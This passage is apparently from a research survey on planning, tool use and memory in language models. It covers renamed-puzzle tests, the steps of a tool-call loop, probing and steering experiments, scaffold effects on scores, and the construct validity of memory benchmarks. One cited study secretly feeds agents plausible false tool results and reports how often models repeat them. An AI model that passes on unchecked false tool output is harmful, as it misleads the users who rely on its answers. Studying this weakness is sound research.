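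How much a planner adds depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compared models working alone with a system that combined them with a planner, on four sets of problems. The system raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 77% to 92%, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way.

### What happens when the names change

Renaming the actions and relations in a planning problem tests whether two systems use the same procedure. In Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves", but the rules, states and shortest plans stay the same. A classical planner only checks whether symbols match, so the new names don't affect it. A system that relies on knowing what people usually do with blocks should do worse.

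Earlier language models did much worse. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave several models 300 four-block problems. When the names changed, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 18%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 40% to 2%. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, fell from 96% to 35%.

Debnath and colleagues gradually replaced the names in the same 40 problems, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the result. An older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced, and 40% with all replaced. It attempted every problem, but more of its plans contained badly formed or impossible actions as names were replaced.

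By 2026 the effect had become small in the best model that Corrêa and colleagues tested. They replaced every name in their 360 problems with a random string:

| System | Solved with the original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
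| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Recognising the disguised puzzles might explain some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, but it can't explain all of it. The model's reasoning text often identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their rules alone. Yet its total fell by seven problems across those four domains and by the same number across the four it never identified.

A model that passes the renaming test could still be using a different procedure from the planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. *EvoPlan* (2026) likewise reports that Qwen3-32B needed a larger reasoning budget to match a symbolic planner on Mystery Blocksworld. That planner scored 70% regardless of the names.

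Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked QwQ-32B's internal values for each renamed action while it reasoned. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the values for "attack" became more like those for other words that stood for the same action in other versions. Inserting these later values near the start of a new attempt raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The model therefore seems to gradually develop a representation that depends less on the names, whereas a classical planner has one from the start.

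QwQ-32B's score also varied with the choice of new names, from 5% to 47% over 15 versions. It did worst with words that suggested a different story, such as "plant" and "harvest". It identified one version made of random strings as Blocksworld and solved it with much less reasoning. A single renamed test can therefore overstate or understate how much a model depends on names.

### The forms of planning compared

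The forms of planning in the table have little in common beyond representing something that hasn't happened yet. More computing time improves the result for several of them, but not for a network that must answer in a single pass. Knowing how one form fails doesn't help much with the others, because a planner that runs out of memory, a chess network that favors safe moves and a translator that leaves out a block need different repairs.

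| | What it represents | Does it compare alternatives? | What extra computation buys | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | Complete states and the actions between them | Yes, explicitly | More states examined | Runs out of time or memory |
| Monte Carlo tree search | A tree of positions with visit counts and estimated values | Yes, through the selection formula | More visits and better estimates | Misses a strong line that it rarely visits |
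| Sokoban network | Routes laid over the board | Yes, competing routes suppress one another | Better plans before the first move | Settles on a flawed or incomplete route |
| Chess network without search | Squares involved in future moves | Sometimes, depending on the position | Nothing within its single pass; adding tree search recovers lost solutions | Later layers override the right move |
| Language model planning a rhyme | A later word or sound | Sometimes; "rabbit" and "habit" were both active | The amount per token is fixed, though larger models plan more | The plan is absent, wrong or has no effect on the words before it |
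| Written plan | Steps and states described in the context | Only if the model writes or otherwise considers them | Room to check, backtrack and work out unfamiliar names | Loses track of the state or proposes an impossible action |
| Language model with a solver | A formal description of the problem, then the solver's states | Yes, in the solver | More search, and more chances to correct the translation | Solves a mistranslated problem |

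## Tool use as a loop between model and software

The label "tool use" covers models that call a solver, search the web, run code, send emails or click through a website. In each case the model only produces output such as text, and another program has to act on that output.

### One currency conversion, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant how much 250 US dollars is worth in euros. The rate changes every day, so the model can't have learned today's rate in training. Following the general procedure in *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), the assistant could answer like this:

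1. The scaffold puts a description of each available tool in the prompt. One description might read, "convert_currency: converts an amount at today's rate. Needs the amount, the currency to convert from and the currency to convert to."
2. The model reads the descriptions and the question, and writes a structured request: `convert_currency(amount=250, from="USD", to="EUR")`. So far this is only text, and nothing has converted any money.
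3. The scaffold recognises the request and runs the conversion program with those three values.
4. The scaffold adds the result, say "215.00", to the context.
5. The model continues from the longer context. It may tell the user "about 215 euros" or request another tool.

### Four parts that can fail separately

The model has four things to get right in this loop, and each can go wrong while the others work:

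| Part | How it could fail here |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call a tool | The model answers from an old exchange rate in its weights |
| Choosing the tool | It calls a tool for stock prices |
| Filling in the arguments | It swaps the two currencies |
| Using the result | It tells the user "215 pounds" |

A single score can hide which part failed. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026), a study of voice assistants, splits the score for requests that need a tool:

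share of correct calls = share with the right tool × share of those with the right arguments

If a model chooses the right tool for 80 of 100 requests and fills in the arguments correctly for 60 of those 80, it scores 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. A model that chooses the right tool only 60 times but never gets an argument wrong also scores 0.60, but only its choice of tools needs fixing. Requests that need no tool get a separate score, which shows whether a model calls a tool every time.

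The weakest part of tool use varies between studies. The model in *Agent Seer* (2026) almost always used tools when it should have, and chose the right ones in 77% of cases, but got every argument right in only 42%. In *ToolWeaver* (2026), choosing the wrong tool was the first error in 71 to 95% of failures. These studies used different tools and tasks, which could explain the difference.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by giving 20 models the same 1,000 tasks. The tasks used 220 real tools, available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. An automated check assigned a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call in 40% of its failures, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 most often failed by combining results wrongly (25%), and GPT-5.4 by stopping too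 early. Across all the models, 63% of failures had causes other than the tool calls, such as misunderstanding the task.

The parts also affect one another. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) traces some wrong arguments to an earlier choice of the wrong tool. In the currency example, a model that calls the stock-price tool can't enter the two currencies, because that tool has no arguments for them. However, *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found no significant correlation between how often a model's calls produced errors and how often it completed its tasks, perhaps because error messages help a model correct its next call.

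Going through the loop can make a model less accurate. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested models on school maths problems containing distracting text, adding the parts of the loop one at a time. Qwen3-32B got 91% right by reasoning in words. Its accuracy fell to 79% when the prompt imposed the format of tool calls without offering any tools, and to 51% when the model could call a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful. A working calculator raised accuracy to 76%, still well below 91%. The models were small or old by current standards, and some of the fall to 51% may be due to the dummy's unhelpful replies. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the full loop lowered the same model's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

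### What happens inside the model

A model's internal values can show whether it needs a tool even when its behaviour doesn't. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks ranging from easy sums to trillion-scale arithmetic and from famous facts to invented ones. They counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. A probe read the model's internal values just before it started writing. When comparing a task that needed a tool with one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89 to 96% of the time. Yet the models called tools far too often, and the smallest made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks.

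As in the rhyming experiments, a model may not use the information a probe can read, so the word "know" in the title is too strong. The probe may also have detected visible signs of difficulty, such as long numbers, although it ranked at least 83% of pairs correctly when both tasks had the same difficulty level.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, looked for internal values that control whether a model calls a tool. They used pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B began a tool call when asked to "write" a function, but answered in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" it. When the researchers copied the values at the end of the prompt, in one middle-to-late layer, from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, the model began a tool call every time.

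The researchers averaged the difference between the two kinds of run over 300 pairs to get a single vector. Adding it started tool calls and subtracting it stopped them. After the researchers adjusted the vector's length, it also worked every time on requests for web searches, database queries and emails. It was less reliable in long customer-support tasks with 16 to 43 tools, where adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls.

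Much of the tendency to call a tool came from the scaffold's text. With the full prompt and a neutral request, the model began a call with 85% probability. This fell almost to zero without the template that shows how to format a call. With only the template, it was close to 100%, even for requests with verbs like "discuss". Such verbs seem to suppress a tendency that the prompt has already created. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in all seven models they tested, though the vector transferred poorly to new requests in one of them. This may help explain the unnecessary calls that Sun and colleagues saw, because neither the template nor the verb depends on whether the model could answer without a tool.

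A model's choice of tool can also be read from its internal values. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged these values over two or three example requests for each tool. They then added the difference between two tools' averages to the model's internal values as it processed a new request. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of cases. Without the change, the models named that tool at most 1% of the time. The method never switched calls between close alternatives such as "send_email" and "send_message".

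Arguments sometimes changed along with the tool. When the researchers steered the model from a stock tool to a search tool on a question about Apple's share price, the argument changed from "AAPL" to "Apple stock price". Giving the model the new tool's name had a similar effect, so it may work out the arguments from the name it has just written. Attempts to steer an argument's value directly failed. This is some evidence that the model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments in separate steps, but the attempts may also have failed because the researchers used the wrong method.

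In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how models use tool results by secretly replacing correct results with plausible false ones. On average, 14 models repeated the false content in 68% of cases for web search, 40% for summaries by another model, and 36% for code output. They often did so on questions they could answer correctly without a tool.

Six of the models also received the same false content in other ways:

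| False content from | As a tool result | In the user's message | As a retrieved document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75% | 77% | 83% |
| Code output | 40% | 2% | 4% |

Web search results seem to act much like any other text in the context, but code output clearly doesn't, so findings about how models read prompts may not apply to every tool. The models could call tools in only some of these conditions, so the label on the text may not be the only cause. Still, an assistant might accept a wrong conversion from its own tool that it would have questioned if the user had typed it.

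### Function calls, code, screens and plain instructions

The assistant could convert the money in several ways, all of which people call tool use:

| Form | What the model produces | What it gets back | Skill it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated function call | A tool's name and arguments, in a format it has practised in training | A result or an error message | Matching a request to a tool's description |
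| Code | A program that fetches the rate and multiplies | The program's output | Programming |
| Screen | Clicks and keystrokes on a converter's web page | A new screenshot | Finding the right place in an image |
| Format described in the prompt | A line such as "CONVERT 250 USD EUR" | Whatever the scaffold inserts | Following an unfamiliar instruction exactly |

The four parts of the loop fit function calls best. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2025) describes OSWorld, a test in which agents receive screenshots and respond with mouse and keyboard actions. These agents have no list of described tools to choose from, and the argument of a click is a position on the screen. A model that never swaps two currencies in a function call could still click outside the "Convert" button.

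Function calls and code have more in common, at least in software work. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding scaffolds, or harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. For five of the models, they compared which files two attempts at the same task had changed, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.80 when the model and scaffold stayed the same, 0.79 when the scaffold changed, and 0.74 when the model changed. The form of tool use therefore made almost no difference to which files a model changed.

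Agents also switch between forms of tool use without being told to. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) gave agents a dedicated set of tools for a software task, but the agents used those tools exclusively in only 6 of 21 runs. A test intended to measure one form can therefore measure another.

Some models can write function calls before instruction training. Wu and colleagues found that untuned Qwen 3 4B wrote calls well, whereas untuned Gemma models wrote them badly even when the researchers supplied the beginning of the answer. Qwen may have seen many tool calls in its ordinary training text, so the result doesn't show that a model can use tools without training on examples.

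Besides sharing the loop, all four forms require a model to recognise when it needs outside help and to fit what comes back into its answer. That supports a broad prediction that false information from outside can mislead the model whichever form it uses. It is much less clear that the forms share a mechanism. The vector that Gong and colleagues found is the best candidate, but they tested it only on function calls.

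### One lookup, two labels

The file assistant from the almond example shows how the labels overlap. If its scaffold searches the notes before every answer, people usually call the lookup "memory". If the model has to request the search, the same lookup is also tool use. A call to a classical planner also counts as both planning and tool use.

An ordinary tool call also includes a step that counts as memory, because the model has to recall "250" and "USD" from the context to fill them in. Zhou and colleagues point out that records of an agent's completed procedures can later become part of its memory.

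The labels can overlap because they describe different aspects of a system. "Memory" means that information comes from the past, "planning" that it concerns the future, and "tool use" that another program performs a step. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) proposes a new category for cases where a tool's output contradicts information stored in the model's weights. If the tool is a database, the same case is also a conflict between two memories. Fixing it requires knowing which source is wrong and what determines which one the model uses, and neither label gives that information.

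### The same model in different scaffolds

The model can't convert any money until the scaffold runs the converter, and the scaffold can also control other parts of the loop, such as whether a tool is called at all. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) explain that a developer can either build a tool call into a fixed workflow, so that it always happens, or let the model decide. When they let GPT-4o-mini decide and described the tool as optional, the model never called it and failed to produce a valid travel plan. When the instructions named the tool as the way to get prices, GPT-4o-mini called it and finished the plan. Claude Opus 5 called the tool with either wording.

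Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the scaffold give mixed results. Liu and Han compared scaffolds and also repeated runs without changing anything, to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 difficult software tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, and so did running the same system again. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold had a clear advantage.

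Particular combinations of model and scaffold did differ. OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks than the other scaffolds with one Qwen model, probably in part because it doesn't continue a response that reaches the length limit. But with a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the difficult tasks. *Harness or Model?* (2026) found a similar reversal with Claude Opus 4.8. The scaffold from the model's own developer scored 9 points lower than a neutral scaffold on tasks in existing software projects and 24 points higher on programming-contest tasks, though there were only 19 contest tasks.

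Other changes to a scaffold have had much larger effects. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a small context window and changed the scaffold to shorten old tool results as the window filled up and to intervene when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169.

The gap was also large on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

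The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize defended its standard setup as the fair way to compare models.

These results are compatible if a scaffold matters most when it fails to provide something the model needs. The three coding scaffolds all gave the models workable tools and usually enough context, so swapping one for another changed little. Lewis's original version and the official ARC-AGI-3 setup made it hard for a model to use what it had already done. On this reading, a low score in a poor scaffold is weak evidence of what the model could do in a better one, and a high score can't be credited to the model alone.

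Scaffolds with similar success rates can lead to different kinds of failure. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds and found that typical failures depended more on the scaffold than on the model. With OpenCode, for example, both models tended to get stuck in idle loops and run out of time.

Training can also fit a model to one scaffold. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the company trains its models with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so the official setup removed something they had learned to rely on. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while the original versions varied far less. Such models have part of their tool-use ability in their weights, but it works fully only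 with the scaffold they were trained on.

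## Whether tests that share a label measure the same ability

If a score depends on the scaffold as well as the model, a test of "tool use" or "memory" may not measure what its name suggests. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists have argued about it since the 1950s, because they can observe people's answers but can't directly observe constructs, which are abilities such as reasoning or memory.

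### Three accounts of a valid test

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what makes a test valid.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 standard for whether a test measures an ability is the most demanding. It requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. A bathroom scale easily meets this standard, since people have weights and a heavier person pushes the pointer further.

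In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl defined an ability by its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other abilities and to observable results. Reasoning, for example, might be defined as tending to go with good working memory but being independent of emotional intelligence. On their account, a reasoning test is valid if its scores show that pattern, whatever mental processes produce the scores.

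Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane focused on the conclusions people draw from scores. A memory score might justify the conclusion that an assistant can answer questions about last week's chat, but not that a hospital can rely on it to remember patients' allergies.

| Account | A test is valid if | What this implies for "one label, one mechanism" |
|---|---|---|
| Borsboom | The ability exists and causes the scores | One label needs one cause, so separate causes suggest separate abilities |
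| Cronbach and Meehl | Its scores relate to other scores as the theory predicts | Different mechanisms can share a label if they occupy the same place in the network |
| Messick and Kane | Evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the scores | The mechanism matters when the conclusion depends on it, as with deleting a record |

Even Borsboom's account doesn't strictly require one mechanism. A functionalist could say that the cause of the test scores is a functional state, which different mechanisms can realize. The dispute between Fodor and Kim over whether such a state can support predictions would then apply here too.

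### Does the network account work for AI?

Freiesleben prefers the network account for language models. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave as if it did. Researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers, so he doubts that anyone can yet meet Borsboom's standard for a complex ability. He also objects that Messick and Kane's account gives researchers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

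He recommends four steps. Researchers first write down the network, then build tests for narrow tasks within it, such as continuing a number sequence. They combine these into a score for each ability and check whether the scores of many models are related as the network predicts. If they aren't, the researchers revise either the tests or the network.

His objection to Borsboom is weaker for memory than for reasoning, his main example. Researchers can delete a note, shrink a cache or restore a model's earlier weights, and see whether the score falls. These experiments provide causal evidence for narrow constructs such as "recall from a file", but no reason to expect that these constructs all share a single cause.

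The network account is also hard to apply to systems that people can rebuild. Suppose researchers test ten bare models and find that the better reasoners also remember more. They then give the five worst reasoners a searchable file of notes, and those five now remember the most. The relation between reasoning and memory has reversed, although no model has changed. Anyone who proposes a network for AI therefore has to specify which combinations of model, scaffold and store it covers.

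Another difficulty is where the network comes from. Freiesleben suggests starting with Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a leading account of how human abilities are related, which psychologists built by analysing people's scores on many tests. He admits that reasoning may have a different place among a language model's abilities than among a person's. When a model's scores don't fit the theory, he would usually suspect the tests first. This is sensible while AI tests are poor, but it could also lead researchers to keep a human category that doesn't apply to AI.

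The network account helps to state what a label means and expose bad tests. Passing its checks doesn't show that systems share a mechanism. Freiesleben argues only that a good fit partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. If labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" pick out different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they didn't. A test's format predicted its rankings better than its label did, and tests with the same scoring method tended to produce similar rankings even when their labels differed.

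One test labelled "bias" ranked models in an order closer to the reasoning tests' rankings than to those of the other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

None of the 56 benchmarks had the label "memory", and the study left out tasks that take more than one exchange. Its results are still a warning for memory tests, because those also differ in format. *MemBench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses only multiple-choice questions so that answers can be scored reliably. A system that can pick "almonds" from a list of four nuts may not be able to produce the word without the list.

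### How often benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded each article's definition of what it was measuring, its choice of tasks, its scoring method and the support for its claims.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
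|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because the reviewers counted many kinds of evidence, including an argument that the design captured what users wanted. The 35.2% figure is more relevant to shared labels, since it means that nearly two thirds of the articles did not compare their test with others of a similar ability. The reviewers also judged 47.8% of the definitions that articles gave to be contested, so two tests can share a name but be designed to measure different things.

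These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the articles and agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Bean and colleagues also explain how a test can measure something extra or miss something important. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a specific format, which can be difficult in itself. Others reused questions from human exams. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

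### Four kinds of memory test

The label "memory" covers a wide range of tests. The simplest is the needle test that researchers use to find retrieval heads. A model can pass it by finding one sentence in a long prompt and copying a few words.

LoCoMo is a question-answering test based on long conversations between two people. According to *AMA* (2026), it has ten conversations, each with about 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens. Of the 1,540 questions in the usual evaluation, 841 need one fact from the conversation, 282 need several, 321 are about time, and 96 also draw on general knowledge.

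Many current models can fit a 16,600-token LoCoMo conversation in their prompts several times over, so they can take the test without an external store by rereading the whole conversation for each question. An assistant that searches a file of notes can also take the test, and both scores will appear in the same column of a results table.

According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), the standard LoCoMo score also leaves out the adversarial questions, which are meant to trick the system. They make up 446 of the 1,986 questions, more than a fifth of the test. An assistant could therefore lose few points for inventing an allergy when it has no record of one.

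*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds information to an agent a piece at a time and tests four "competencies":

- **Accurate retrieval:** returning a fact the agent received earlier.
- **Test-time learning:** picking up a new pattern from examples in the conversation.
- **Long-range understanding:** making sense of a long body of text as a whole.
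- **Selective forgetting:** using a new fact in place of one that it has made obsolete.

*CMI-Mem* (2026) calls these dimensions "orthogonal", meaning independent. The first and last can even conflict. An assistant that keeps every statement forever has the best chance of retrieving any of them, but it also keeps the outdated ones. Test-time learning differs more from both, because the agent has to work out a rule that nobody stated.

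Other benchmarks divide memory differently. Tan and colleagues separate factual memory, such as which dishes a user likes, from reflective memory, such as the general taste those dishes suggest. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tested three types of memory in dialogues of increasing length. Recall of isolated facts hardly changed, and recall of facts spread over time declined steadily. The third type, which the paper calls "cognitive memory", is the ability to keep later replies consistent with earlier constraints, and it collapsed quickly. Recall of isolated facts was therefore a poor guide to cognitive memory.

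*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can use what they remember. It has 701 tasks, each split into sessions that depend on earlier ones. In one shopping task, an agent buys a television, then a compact soundbar, then a wall mount. The instructions say that compact soundbars go with one type of mount but not another, so the agent has to know which soundbar it bought. Other tasks involve planning a group trip, searching the web with a growing list of conditions, or working through proofs and derivations in mathematics and physics.

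Adapting each test to the almond example makes the differences clearer:

| Test | A version about the allergy | What can lower the score besides forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Needle in a long text | Find "I am allergic to almonds" in the middle of a novel | Little, apart from the length of the text |
| LoCoMo | Work out from 27 chats when the user discovered the allergy | Mistakes about dates, or in combining statements |
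| MemoryAgentBench | Replace "almonds" with "hazelnuts" after new test results | Depends on the competency; here, trusting the older statement |
| MemoryArena | Buy a cake, then an icing that suits both the cake and the allergy | Poor shopping, planning or reasoning |

### The reported fall from LoCoMo to MemoryArena

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* reports that models with near-perfect LoCoMo scores "plummet to 40–60%" on MemoryArena. But in the version of the original MemoryArena paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the average success rate over the five sets of tasks ranged from 12% to 23%, depending on the system. Every system scored zero on the travel tasks. Success rates between 40% and 60% were common only on the physics tasks, of which there were 20, though some scores for partial progress also fall in that range.

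The survey also says that task completion in MemoryArena fell from over 80% to about 45% when a model with only a long context replaced an active memory agent. The published results don't support this either. GPT-5.1-mini averaged 16% with its full history in the prompt, and between 12% and 15% depending on which of four dedicated memory systems it used instead.

He and colleagues say that agents with "near-saturated" results on tests like LoCoMo perform poorly on MemoryArena. But their main results don't include LoCoMo scores for the same systems, so those results can't show how much lower the MemoryArena scores are.

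Part of the gap comes from the scoring, so a large fall would not necessarily mean that the agents had forgotten more. LoCoMo scores each question separately, but a shopping task has six purchases and counts as a success only if all six are right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of purchases right but completed only 12% of the tasks. If each purchase had independently had a 79% chance of being right, it would have completed about 24% of them (0.79⁶ ≈ 0.24).

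The researchers also gave an agent the correct results of all earlier sessions, with short summaries of how to reach them, so it had little need to remember anything. Its success rate rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics and from 6% to 11% in web search, but stayed below 6% in shopping and travel. Most of the failures must therefore have had causes other than a missing record, such as the agent being unable to use the information or carry out the next step.

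The results within MemoryArena are more informative about the label, because the researchers kept the model the same and changed only its memory system. Adding Mem0's notes raised GPT-5.1-mini's success rate in web search from 6% to 24% but lowered it in physics from 45% to 25%. The physics figures come from few tasks, but a drop there makes sense. The web searches produced very long records, which are easier to use when summarized, while a derivation may depend on an exact earlier result that the summary leaves out. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) also describes the domains as making different demands on memory, from reusing a procedure to keeping track of preferences.

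Individual cases show the same trade-off. One traveller wanted a breakfast that cost within 10% of another traveller's $48 lunch. An agent with a summary of about 3,000 characters chose a $45 breakfast, while an agent with the full 20,000-character history chose one for $19. In the soundbar task, the agent with the full history chose the right wall mount. An agent that relied on keyword search did not, because its search did not return the earlier purchase.

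### Human categories applied to AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to score AI systems by categories of human ability. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten areas of ability, each worth 10%, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities. GPT-5, now an older model, scored 57% overall.

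Three of the ten areas are types of memory. Working memory is the ability to hold and manipulate information during a task. Long-term storage is the ability to learn and keep new information, for example by remembering a story or following a user's preferences without a reminder. Long-term retrieval is the ability to access stored knowledge fluently and accurately. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that older versions of CHC theory combined storage and retrieval into one factor, so the number of categories isn't settled even in the theory of human abilities.

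GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 for storage, 4 for retrieval and 4 for working memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) breaks these scores down. For working memory, GPT-5 got full marks with text, none with sound, a quarter with images and video, and half when it had to combine types of input. For retrieval, it got two thirds of the marks for fluency and none for avoiding false statements. The two scores of 4 therefore reflect different weaknesses.

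"Retrieval" also means something different here than in MemoryAgentBench. The fluency tests include quickly listing ideas, or words with a common feature such as the same first letter. MemoryAgentBench tests whether an agent can return a particular fact it received earlier. A model could do very well on one and fail the other, and a better search of the file assistant's notes would help only with returning earlier facts.

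Separating storage from retrieval is still useful, because a system that never recorded the allergy needs a different repair from one that recorded it but can't find it. But the zero for storage applies to GPT-5 without an external store. The file assistant's storage score depends on whether its notes count as part of the system.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks scores from a single test session should not count for much, because they can't distinguish lasting abilities from temporary ones. He treats general intelligence as a property cluster in Boyd's sense, so he wants evidence that its abilities persist, and he complains that current models use long prompts and searches "to fake persistence". He would therefore retest models after a delay, with the context cleared and search switched off. If the score collapsed, he would conclude that the original test had measured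 the database rather than the model.

Those tests are worth running, but the conclusion depends on whether they evaluate the model alone or the whole assistant. The same is true of Xu and colleagues' view that notes are only memos. A failure after someone removes a store shows that the system relied on it, but not that the memory was fake. H.M. could no longer form lasting memories after surgeons removed parts of his medial temporal lobes, but nobody concluded that his earlier ability had belonged to those lobes and not to him.

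Reynolds's proposed weights also show the risk of borrowing human data. He argues that a system that can't store new information lacks something essential to general intelligence, and that equal weights hide this. Yet his example, based partly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in people, lowers the weight of storage from 10% to 7%. People rarely lose storage completely while their other abilities still work, so human scores provide little evidence of how much storage should count in a system where this is normal. Reynolds presents the weights as a starting point and wants to replace them with results from experiments on AI.

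Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, are more cautious about human tests, though they keep human categories. Psychologists design their tests for human adults, who can be expected to share basic abilities. AI systems may lack some of these abilities, and may have seen the test questions in training. Prunty and colleagues instead use existing AI benchmarks and rate each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of 18 abilities, including several types of memory. They then estimate the level at which a system begins to fail.

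They compare this with the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing she cleared 85% of her jumps, since the percentage depends on how high the bar was. The method should make scores from different memory tests easier to compare, but it doesn't show which mechanism a system uses, because a system could answer a question with a high memory demand from its weights, a prompt or a file. The survey *Learning to Remember* takes a similar position on vocabulary. It uses terms such as "episodic" and "semantic" to compare designs, and warns readers not to take them as evidence that AI memory works like human memory.

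### Swapping the stores

The tests above usually change the questions, the store and the other skills required all at once. To find out whether there is an ability apart from the store, researchers could ask the same questions of the same model and change only where the facts are:

1. Invent several hundred people and give each an allergy, so that the model can't know the answers already.
2. Supply the facts in three ways. Train one copy of the model on varied descriptions of them, put them in the prompt of a second copy, and save them as notes for a third, with software that searches the notes.
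3. Ask every copy the same kinds of question: what Ana is allergic to, who is allergic to almonds, whether Ana can eat marzipan, what she is allergic to after a correction, and what someone who was never mentioned is allergic to.
4. Remove each store in turn by restoring the original weights, clearing the conversation or emptying the file.
5. Corrupt each store in turn by changing the allergy to walnuts for a random half of the people.

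The corrupted half should now get the answer "walnuts" while the other half stays the same. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, which could happen just because the intervention damaged the model in general.

A further version would put all the facts in all three sources but name a different nut in each, such as "almonds" in the weights, "walnuts" in the conversation and "hazelnuts" in the file. The answer would then indicate which source the model used. This works only when the sources conflict, and the conflict may itself change the model's behaviour. Putting the same nut in all three and removing one source at a time would show whether the others can serve as backups.

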